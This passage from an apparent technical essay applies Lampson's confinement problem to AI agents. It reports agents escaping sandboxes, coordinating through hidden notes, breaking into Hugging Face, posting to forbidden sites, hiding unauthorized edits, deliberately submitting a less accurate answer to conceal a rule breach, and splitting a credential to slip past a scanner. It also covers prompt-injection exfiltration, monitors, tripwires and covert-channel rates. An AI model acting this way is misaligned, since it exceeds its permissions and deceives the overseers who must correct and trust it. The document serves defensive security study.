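An outside party reported a way around the filter. A malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter let the files through because the address was on its list of allowed addresses. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox "worked perfectly", even though the attacker received the data.

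In Lampson's terms, the data left through a legitimate channel, like salaries encoded in a bill. The repair resembles masking. A new filter inside the virtual machine passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the credential issued for that session, so the agent can no longer choose whose account receives the files. Anthropic now regards approving an address as permitting the use of every function available there, including functions nobody considered when approving it.

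The caller can also introduce the attack. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Lampson's masking rule can't help when the caller unknowingly passes on the attacker's specification.

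Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, examined 11 real attacks on AI agents and classed most of them as breaches of secure information flow. They also explain why the old remedies are hard to apply. The developer of an ordinary app can write down once what the app needs to do, but an agent's task changes with every request. If a user tells an agent to comment on a particular bug report, it needs permission to write only in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same report, it no longer needs permission to write anywhere. A person or program has to work out the new permissions each time, possibly after the agent has read something an attacker wrote.

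### Following private data through an agent

Information-flow control is an older security technique that restricts where data may go, regardless of how the program handling it behaves. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how the technique works for agents. The system labels each piece of data with the people who may read it, gives anything derived from that data a label at least as strict, and checks the label before the agent acts.

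Microsoft's example is an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex some unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to them, has asked about sales. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply based on both gets the label

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. The check doesn't depend on whether the agent understood that the figures were confidential, or on whether the reply really contains them. Microsoft and GitHub have built experimental versions into some of their agent software.

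*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system called GAAP. It is designed for an adversary who sees everything the language model reads, controls everything it writes, and may control the outside services that the agent contacts. This matches Lampson's problem, in which the confined program may be arbitrary and its owner may receive what it leaks. GAAP guarantees that the adversary learns no private data except what the user has agreed to disclose to the model's provider or to services under the adversary's control.

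Suppose a user asks an agent to check in for a flight, which requires a passport number:

1. The model writes a plan that refers to the passport number by name, without seeing the number.
2. GAAP runs the plan. It looks up the number and labels it "passport number", and anything computed from it gets the same label.
3. Before the plan contacts the airline, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed the airline to have the passport number. If there is no decision on record, it asks the user and can remember the answer.
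4. GAAP records the disclosure. If the airline later returns a confirmation, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number, so the agent can't email it to a friend without permission.

A plan can also reveal data without sending them. If it emails a shop only when the user is over 65, the email's arrival reveals something about the user's age. GAAP therefore applies the label "date of birth" to every step that depends on the comparison. When GAAP blocks a step, the plan continues with an error message that has the same label, so the refusal doesn't become a signal.

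Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked them all. Each of the seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded on some tasks against a system in which a second language model must approve each action, and five against one in which an isolated model writes the rules. On two standard sets of tasks, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and cost 2.9 times as much to run. It completed 10% fewer tasks on the harder set.

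Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover private data that the user types into the prompt, or the timing and order of the prompts. They also say it protects confidentiality but not integrity, so an injected instruction can still make the agent do the wrong thing without leaking private data.

GAAP also relies on descriptions of each outside service that specify who receives what. If the description of a file-storage service named the company but not the account, a user who allowed the company to have a file might also be allowing an upload to an attacker's account there, as in the Cowork leak. GAAP depends on the user's decisions too, and a user who approves requests by habit will eventually approve sending data to an attacker. In a run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user about 1.5 questions per task, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93%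 of its permission requests.

GAAP labels a user's private data because the attacker wants those data. But one AI system could send another a useful message that contains no private data, such as "this task is impossible" or "look in this folder", and GAAP's labels would give no basis for blocking it.

### Notes in a package service

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

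The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, an internal service that many sandboxes shared.

The first notes appeared there two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It left a message in the package service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login for the service, so they didn't have to break into anything.

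By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes, through a flaw that made the package service fetch outside addresses for them. In late June, agents used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the service. The volume of their activity brought the service down on 4 July.

OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared login, blocked the flaws it had found and switched to a new copy on 6 July. The old notes were gone. Testing resumed the next day, and on 8 July agents were leaving notes again, this time in folder names instead of file contents. Agents also got back onto the internet that day through a previously unknown flaw, some hours before the first new note, so the notes don't explain this second escape. The agents then used login details that people had accidentally published, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take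 over parts of those systems between 11 and 13 July.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of testing, so most never took part.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had also switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

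### The incident under Lampson's rules

Total isolation would have prevented all this, because the agents could not have called the package service. But agents that can't install software are of little use for this kind of testing.

Lampson's transitivity rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. The package service was not confined. Its job was to fetch software from the internet, so an agent without internet access could call a program that had it. OpenAI evidently trusted the service, but Lampson's rule requires that a trusted program not help a confined one leak. The service did help, because it had exploitable flaws and, even when it worked as intended, let one user see traces of what others had done. As METR understands it, the service's makers never explicitly designed it to keep users apart.

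An engineer can use the rule to find the weak point without knowing the particular flaws. In April 2026, an engineer applying it would have had to cut the package service off from the internet or show that the service was safe, which is very hard to do for a large commercial product. OpenAI's new design applies the rule almost word for word by no longer allowing high-risk sandboxes "direct or transitive Internet access".

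The notes used a storage channel. Lampson counts stored data as a leak when an *unconfined* program can read them. The readers here were in sandboxes, but every one of them could call the package service, so none was confined in Lampson's sense. If the sandboxes had been sealed, the agents could have exchanged notes without anything getting out.

The July rebuild bears out Lampson's warning that kinds of storage are hard to identify. OpenAI had restricted what agents could ask the service to do, but folder names could also hold text. Another difficulty was that the people in charge of incident response still didn't appreciate the significance of the notes when the service was rebuilt. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the notes in late May, and on 27 June staff traced an alert to agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

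Masking would have required OpenAI to decide everything the agents could write into the service. Allowing them only to request packages from a fixed list, for example, would have stopped messages in English but not every signal. One agent on the ExploitGym test realised it could see which packages others had fetched, so an agent could in principle signal through its choice of package. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the service would remove this channel too.

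The rule that a confined program must be memoryless failed in more than one way. The notes remained after the agent that wrote them had finished, and after a sandbox reset returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator rights. Anthropic warns of a similar problem in ordinary products, where an agent rereads any injected instruction in its saved memory or project files every time it starts.

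Training is a less obvious kind of memory. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change during a run, but if the developer then trains the model on what happened, the next run starts with different weights. Deleting the notes did not undo the effects of training. OpenAI reports that the agents that started leaving notes again on 8 July had been in training while the first notes and the route to the internet were available. It also found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and that the more serious cases became sharply more common as training went on.

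It's hard to tell how much the agents' behavior came from training, and METR did not investigate this. The agent that started the main board spent seven hours testing what it could do with folders before it thought of using them for messages, which looks more like working out an idea than remembering one. OpenAI says only that the earlier training "likely" made the idea more evident.

Other experiments suggest that training can pass on information that nobody would notice in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the second model may also pick up related traits. If a developer trained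 a new model on the outputs of a confined one, the new model could become a receiver without decoding a message.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect appears reliably in several OpenAI models, but outsiders can't easily check this explanation there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Whatever the cause, transmitting a fondness for cats doesn't show that a model could transmit an escape plan.

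### No agreement beforehand

The two programs in Lampson's file-lock example can interpret each other's signals because somebody wrote them to work together. But nobody had arranged where OpenAI's agents would leave their notes or what the notes would look like.

The agents could communicate without a prior arrangement partly because the notes were in a kind of abbreviated English and stayed in place until a reader found them. The agent that started the main board also knew that other agents were present, because it had seen their package requests. In its first message, which was a few words long, it asked for ideas about a bug. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

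Being copies probably helped the agents communicate. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The agents also tended to have the same ideas. One group started a board about five hours before the main one, in the same package service, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart. A sender can therefore start to predict where a copy of itself will look by considering where it would look itself.

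The receiver doesn't have to be an exact copy of the sender. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had publicly released, while the rest ran an unreleased research model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in July 2026 while testing several companies' models with internet access deliberately switched on. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded, so leaving notes is probably not unique to models trained by OpenAI.

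None of this shows that copies could find each other through a covert channel such as the speed of a processor cache. A sender would have to choose a code and one of many physical effects, and a receiver would have to look for that effect at the right moment. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, had readable text and plenty of time. But agents that have met on a message board can use it to agree on a code for later use. By 13 July, some of the OpenAI agents had agreed on a way to sign messages cryptographically because they worried about impostors.

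### No owner

Nobody outside OpenAI was waiting for the agents' messages, and the agents weren't trying to deliver OpenAI's secrets to anyone. They were trying to pass a test. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, METR's analysis found that 97 were interested in learning about the program that scored the test or in gaining access to it. (METR had AI agents do this classification and didn't have time to check it in detail.)

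Much of the help the agents gave one another did not benefit the helper. Some set up scripts that would run after they had submitted their answers and stopped running themselves, to report to the others how the scoring worked. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test. In their recorded reasoning, they often mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective".

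OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes that their unofficial collaboration grew out of this. If so, copies of an AI may not be natural allies, and different training might make them much less willing to help one another. Even with this training, at least one agent decided that the attack on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. But a few refusals don't close a channel if hundreds of other agents are reading the same board.

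To the extent that anyone gave the orders, one of the confined programs did. A single agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Lampson's definition does not cover an owner inside the sandbox, though his rules would restrict such an owner like any other confined program.

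Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They may be right, but this incident is weak evidence for their view, because the agents shared an internet-connected service that hadn't been built to keep them apart, and people who had noticed the problem let the test continue.

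Copies are in one respect easier to deal with than Lampson's owner, because the operators control them. A company that holds all the copies can run them one at a time, give each its own services, erase everything afterwards and avoid training on the results. It would lose the speed of running thousands at once. These precautions work only while the company holds every copy. Once it releases a model to the public, copies run on other people's computers and read the web, and a note on a public page might reach a copy that the sandbox's operators cannot switch off.

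## Leaking data compared with acting on the world

Lampson wanted to prevent a program from disclosing data, while writers on AI confinement worry more about what a superintelligent system might do. To them, a leak matters mainly as a step towards acting on the world. Leaked data has no effect until someone receives it, but a program can delete a backup or falsify a test result without a receiver.

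A confined program could act on the world by taking control of the host and using the host's connections, or by getting its caller to act. Lampson's problem excludes the first route by assuming that access control works. It does not exclude the second, because the program may tell its caller anything.

### Biba's reversal of the secrecy rules

Protecting the host from the program is an integrity problem, which security researchers have studied for nearly as long as confinement. Biba set out the best-known integrity model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. Earlier work on military computers had concentrated on who could read classified information, and Biba also wanted to control who could change it.

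In Biba's sense, part of a computer system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. The code doesn't have to be a good one, just as a person of integrity may hold consistently to mistaken principles. Biba calls an improper change *sabotage*. It can be direct, as when one program overwrites another's code, or indirect, as when a program supplies a subroutine that misbehaves once another program runs it. (Biba compares these to attacking someone with a knife and poisoning their food.)

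Biba's strict integrity policy takes the secrecy rules of the Bell–LaPadula model and turns them round:

| | A program may read | A program may write |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy levels | At its own level and below | At its own level and above |
| Integrity levels | At its own level and above | At its own level and below |

The secrecy rules let information move only upwards, while the integrity rules let it move only downwards, from more trustworthy places to less trustworthy ones. If an AI system has a low integrity level and the log of its tests has a high one, the AI can't write to the log.

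Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, express the same idea by swapping the labels in noninterference. "Secret" becomes "tainted", meaning that an untrusted source may have influenced the data, and "public" becomes "untainted". The requirement that secret data not affect public outputs becomes a requirement that tainted data not affect untainted outputs.

Results about noninterference carry over because only the labels differ. On the machine with two memory cells, P can't send O a bit because no command from P changes O's cell, and for the same reason P can't corrupt what O has stored there. The seL4 theorem carries over too. If its assumptions hold and the policy bars an AI's partition from influencing the one that holds the AI's test log, no program in the AI's partition can alter the log, however intelligent that program is.

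One of the theorem's gaps even matters less here. Timing is enough to leak a salary, but slowing down the program that keeps the log doesn't in itself change the entries. (It might if that program skipped any check that took too long.)

Noninterference doesn't make the data correct, though, and Li and colleagues warn that it gives a weaker kind of integrity than people need in practice. A faulty logging program can fill the log with nonsense without any outside influence. Biba avoided this problem by assuming that someone had already verified that the protected part of the system behaved properly. This assumption is reasonable for a small logging program. Nobody could verify a large AI in the same way, but in this arrangement the proof doesn't have to cover the AI's correctness, because the AI is what the log needs protection from.

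### What an AI might tamper with

Lampson's dishonest service tries only to get the customer's data to the service's owner. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses a much broader threat model. It starts from the thesis that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to develop subgoals such as protecting itself, improving itself and acquiring resources. The paper adds that even if the thesis is wrong, it may still serve as a rough upper bound on the difficulty of containment.

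An AI with these subgoals might falsify the results of its tests or monitoring, hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, and break into computers on the internet. Its methods would depend on its abilities. One that was good at hacking might exploit flaws in the sandbox, while one that was good at inventing technology might find surprising physical side channels. A skilled manipulator would try to manipulate the staff, and an AI that could offer or threaten something valuable could bargain with them.

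An *air gap*, which physically disconnects a machine from every network, would probably have satisfied Lampson, because the salary data couldn't get out. Babcock and colleagues assume that a laboratory can create one, but explain why it isn't enough to contain an AI. The AI still shares a machine with the software that tests and monitors it, and the air gap doesn't stop the AI from altering that software or the hardware underneath.

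They also discuss *tripwires*, monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious, such as the AI modifying its own code. The AI mustn't be able to disable a tripwire (integrity) or find out exactly what sets it off (confidentiality). The same boundary inside the host could provide both protections. Designing for the developers is harder, because they may switch off a tripwire that keeps raising false alarms.

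In 2017 none of this had much support from experience with AI. Babcock and colleagues relied on the record of ordinary security products, and found that critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualisation system they looked at.

### Two escapes in 2026

By 2026, AI developers were reporting escapes by their own models. Anthropic describes one in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers put an early version of the model in a sandbox that could reach only a few network services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

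The model built an exploit in several steps and gained broad access to the internet, which the researcher learned from an unexpected email. Up to that point, the model had done what the user asked. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public, apparently to show that it had succeeded.

Anthropic points out that this was not a full escape. The sandbox was separate from the machines that ran the model and stored its weights, and the model didn't reach those machines or any other internal system. Outside testers found that an early version could get out of sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes. In a test with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date patches, it found no new way out.

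OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a second model, which got round its sandbox without being asked to. It was an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a considerable improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour looking for a way round the sandbox, found a flaw, and posted its results on GitHub.

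Both sets of posts are leaks in Lampson's sense. But the dishonest service in his examples leaks data while obeying every access rule, whereas these models broke the rules first and then needed no covert channel. The failures were in enforcing access rules, which he assumed other people had already solved.

### A task or an agenda

Anthropic investigated the Mythos Preview escape and a few dozen other incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It is fairly confident that the models were trying to complete users' tasks by means the users didn't want, and weren't pursuing a hidden goal. *The AGI Containment Problem* had likewise predicted that security risks would arise from accidents and defects.

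In Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, Professor Oli Buckley, a cyber security expert, takes a similar view of the Hugging Face break-in, concluding that "capability is not the same thing as intent". He compares the incident to asking a dog to fetch a ball with the garden gate left open. The dog may get one from the park down the road, but it hasn't gone rogue, and the mistake was leaving the gate open.

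This reading fits the evidence well, but Buckley's further remark that the system did exactly what it was told is too generous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes those agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. In the GitHub case, which according to Fortune (2026) involved one of the same models, OpenAI had named the only place where the model was allowed to post. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, at the cost of an hour's work and a broken sandbox. (OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.)

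Concealment fits the picture of the dog less well. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions of Mythos Preview seemed to know that they had broken a rule and tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files without permission, then kept its edits out of the record of changes. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during such episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. A program may well hide something just to get a task accepted, but doing so also removes the evidence people would use to tell whether it was completing a task or pursuing an agenda.

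A program's motive makes no difference to whether a sandbox can contain it. A sandbox that can hold any program can hold one with its own agenda, and a flawed sandbox can let out a program that is only trying to complete its task. Motive matters more for detection. Mythos Preview emailed the researcher, and the OpenAI model posted openly, because reporting the result was part of the task. These cases are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a system with its own agenda, since it would have good reason to keep quiet.

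Good behaviour on average is only partly reassuring. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

### The answer that the caller asked for

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers the case where this route is completely closed because the program can neither break nor influence its host. An *Oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. Even a perfectly confined Oracle can affect the world through its answers. It might manipulate, bribe or blackmail the people who read them, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects eventually lead someone to release it.

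Lampson could leave the answer to the caller unrestricted because the secrets are the caller's own, but that reasoning applies to confidentiality and not to integrity. In Li and colleagues' terms, everything an untrusted AI writes is tainted, and the caller who reads it is the person whose decisions most need protection. A strict integrity policy would stop the caller from reading any of it, which would make the AI useless.

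Programmers have the same difficulty with data from the internet. Li and colleagues describe the usual solution, called *endorsement*, in which a trusted program checks tainted data and then treats it as untainted. In one of their examples, a function accepts a number that anyone might have written, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and endorses the result. This guarantees that the number isn't negative, but not that it is the right number.

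A caller who acts on an AI's answer endorses it, and the protection is only as good as the check on that answer. Lampson's masking rule doesn't help here, because applying it to the answer would require callers to work out the answer themselves. The company can work out its own bill for using the tax program, but if it could calculate its taxes as easily, it wouldn't need the program.

There is an exception when a question has only one correct answer and the caller can check it without knowing it in advance. Suppose the caller asks for the prime factors of 8,051 in ascending order, and the program answers "83, 97". The caller can multiply the two numbers and check that both are prime. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so any other answer would fail the check. The program can choose only whether to answer correctly and how long to take.

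Few questions are like this. A caller who asks for a new drug can state requirements and test whether a molecule meets them, but many molecules might pass, and the program chooses among them. The program is useful because it can make that choice, but the caller can mask less of the answer when relying more on the program's judgement.

### Evidence and restitution

Lampson set aside the problem of a service that does "not perform as advertised", partly because wrong output gives the customer evidence for a claim against the supplier. This argument holds only if the customer can recognise that the output is wrong and the supplier can compensate for the loss.

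A company can check its tax figures by having an accountant recalculate them. But suppose a superintelligence writes the control software for an electricity grid and includes a flaw that takes effect only under a rare combination of loads. The software passes every test, and although the flaw is there in the code, nobody recognises it until it causes a blackout.

Anthropic saw a small case of this in its tests. An early version of Mythos Preview accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method that the rules prohibited. It didn't report this, but worked out its own answer and reasoned that the one it submitted shouldn't be too accurate. The submitted answer alone would have looked like a plausible estimate. Anthropic found out because it could also read the model's reasoning.

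With AI systems, leaks can be visible and bad work hidden, the reverse of Lampson's contrast. The posts that followed the two escapes were public, while callers might not be able to recognise bad work by a capable and deceptive system.

Lampson's expectation that the caller will notice wrong output still holds where checking is much easier than doing the work, as with the factors of a number or a formal proof. Records of how the program reached its answer also help, provided that the program can't alter them. Protecting the host's integrity therefore helps the caller too, although someone still has to understand the records.

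Restitution carries over less well. Operators who bought an AI could claim compensation from its developer, which gives the developer the same incentive as the tax firm to supply a careful program, but operators who built their own AI have nobody to claim from. The AI itself owns nothing it could forfeit. Compensation also helps only if money can make up for the damage.

The GitHub case shows that withdrawing information may not undo its release. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a rival company. The submission described a better way to train small language models, so its spread did little harm. If an AI published the design of a weapon or someone's medical records, the release would be just as impossible to undo and could do much more harm.

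Anthropic advised outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where its reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. In effect, this advice limits the model to settings where Lampson's argument still works. The same restriction would rule out much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence, since the decisions they would most want its help with are often irreversible.

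### Five games with an imaginary AI

If the caller can't always judge the answers, it matters a great deal whether a confined AI could persuade its caller to do something disastrous. The best-known evidence is the AI-box experiments that Chalmers cited, which Yudkowsky began in 2002 to challenge people who said that nothing an AI wrote could persuade them to release it.

One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second). The gatekeeper can resist in any way, including refusing to be convinced, but has to keep talking. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. Only a deliberate release counts, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out".

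Yudkowsky played the AI in both games, in March and July 2002, and both gatekeepers released him. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped with three wins in five games.

Only the players know what they said, because the rules forbid either of them to reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky justifies this rule by saying that people who read the winning argument would insist it wouldn't have worked on them. He has revealed only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

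Yampolskiy criticised the experiments as unscientific and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible. Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal, and as a measurement they are very weak. The same person played the AI every time, and the gatekeepers were volunteers. Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after the second game, although he says he had already been following the ones that applied to the AI player. Even if the five games were a fair random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%.

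The criticism has less force against the narrower claim Yudkowsky was testing. If someone says that no conversation could change their mind, one game in which their mind changes is enough to refute them, even if the other player set out to do so. This depends on believing the players' reports. It also falls well short of showing that confinement is impossible, since the last two gatekeepers held out against the same opponent.

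It isn't obvious whether a real AI would find the task easier or harder. Several rules favour the AI player. The single gatekeeper can't consult anyone, and the AI player decides the result of any test, so a promised cure for cancer works if the AI player says it does. But the gatekeeper knows that the cure isn't real and that the AI is a person in a chat room. Someone operating a real system might have a sick child and want the cure, but they might also be far more frightened of making a mistake.

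Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers, like Guillotine's administrators. He also suggested letting the AI player win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous gift. The second variant is probably closer to the real danger. Babcock and colleagues warn that someone might release an AI by doing something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a cable, without understanding what it does. The original rules exclude this kind of accident.

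The games are almost useless for defence because their logs are secret, so nobody can find out which arguments worked and train operators to resist them. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that people had not yet explored countermeasures or the ways an AI might get someone to open its container by mistake.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

There is much more evidence about how people supervise real AI systems, though it bears on a different question. When Anthropic released Claude Code, it relied on users to control the agent, which asked for permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests.

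The 93% figure is the share of all requests that users approved, not the share of dangerous requests they would approve. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the user approves 930. The 70 refusals could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them, so the approval rate doesn't show whether the user is any good at spotting harm. We would also expect a high rate if most of the requests were reasonable.

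The figure does show that approving had become routine, so a harmful request would arrive in a long run of harmless ones. Anthropic adds that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each. This decline in attention is stronger evidence against relying on approvals than the percentage is. It still isn't evidence about persuasion, because Claude was asking for permission to do its work, not trying to persuade anyone. A laboratory that confined a superintelligence could also choose and train the few people who dealt with it, as Babcock and colleagues recommend, although they might face much cleverer deception.

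Anthropic first responded by improving the host, putting Claude Code in a sandbox where the agent can work without asking for approval as long as it writes only inside its own workspace and stays off the network. This cut approval requests by 84%. Anthropic later automated some of the remaining approvals with a system that catches about 83% of the agent's oversteps before they take effect.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval roughly twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. They seem to watch the direction of the work instead of judging each step, which may be sensible because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved.

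OpenAI saw this with the model that posted to GitHub, or one like it. While working on a problem, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it used a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the whole credential never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI now has a monitor that reviews the entire run and can pause it for the user to look at. In this case, reading the model's comments to the user would have been enough to detect the evasion, because the model had written there that it was getting round the scanner.

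## Whether a limit on leaked bits limits the harm

A login credential is only a few hundred bits long, so a program that can't get one past a scanner might still leak it through a very slow channel. Lampson accepted that closing every covert channel could take too many resources, and he offered limiting their capacity as a less demanding alternative. To use it, a customer needs to know a channel's capacity, which engineers can often calculate, and how much leakage is tolerable, which is much harder to decide.

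### What a very noisy channel carries

Suppose the confined program keeps the processor busy for a millisecond to send a 1 and leaves it idle for a millisecond to send a 0. An observer times its own work and guesses which bit was sent. Other programs also use the machine, so the guess is wrong 49% of the time.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard definition of capacity, which comes from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. The definition uses *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a value, measured in bits. A channel's capacity is the most the received signal can reduce the receiver's uncertainty about what the sender sent.

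If the sender uses 1s and 0s equally often, the receiver starts with one bit of uncertainty. After a reading that is wrong with probability *p*, an uncertainty of H(*p*) remains. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the capacity of each use is therefore

$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With no errors, each use carries one bit. With an error rate of 50%, the readings are coin tosses and carry nothing. (At 100%, the capacity is one bit again, because the receiver can reverse every reading.)

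At 49%, H(*p*) is about 0.99971, which leaves a capacity of 0.00029 bits per use. The program can use the channel 1,000 times a second, so it can send about 0.29 bits a second, or some 25,000 bits a day, enough for about 500 words of ordinary text.

A crude code repeats each bit, and the receiver takes a majority vote. With about 13,500 repetitions, which take 13.5 seconds, the vote is right 99% of the time. The best codes need about 3.5 seconds per bit, averaged over a long message.

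### The Orange Book's limits

The US Department of Defense gave figures for tolerable leakage in its 1985 criteria for secure computer systems, the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes channels above 100 bits a second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below one bit a second in most settings. It also recommends that, wherever possible, a system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

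| Rate | Status in the Orange Book | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | High above this rate | 2.6 seconds | 2.5 years |
| 1 bit a second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 4 minutes | 250 years |
| 0.29 bits a second (the noisy channel above) | Acceptable in most settings, but worth recording | 15 minutes | 880 years |
| 0.1 bits a second | Recording recommended above this rate | 43 minutes | 2,500 years |

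The limits were a compromise, because slowing a channel often slows the whole machine. They make sense if harm grows with the volume of data. A spy who wants a gigabyte of personnel files would need more than 250 years at one bit a second, so administrators have time to notice. But the same rate leaks a 512-bit encryption key in under nine minutes. Millen made this point about keys of that size, and added that the 100-bit figure came from teletypes and that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits a second.

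*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained, fast leak would compromise. Limiting the leak rate is appropriate for the second kind. A cryptographic key belongs to the first, because the total number of leaked bits matters and a leak at any rate above zero eventually reveals the whole key.

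Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel with zero capacity can still be unsafe. In their example, a channel sends its first bit in one tick of the clock, its second in two, its third in four, and so on, without errors. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity, which is defined as the long-run rate, is zero. Yet a four-bit message gets through perfectly in 15 ticks. They therefore propose that designers use capacity together with a *small message criterion*, which specifies what length of message may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy.

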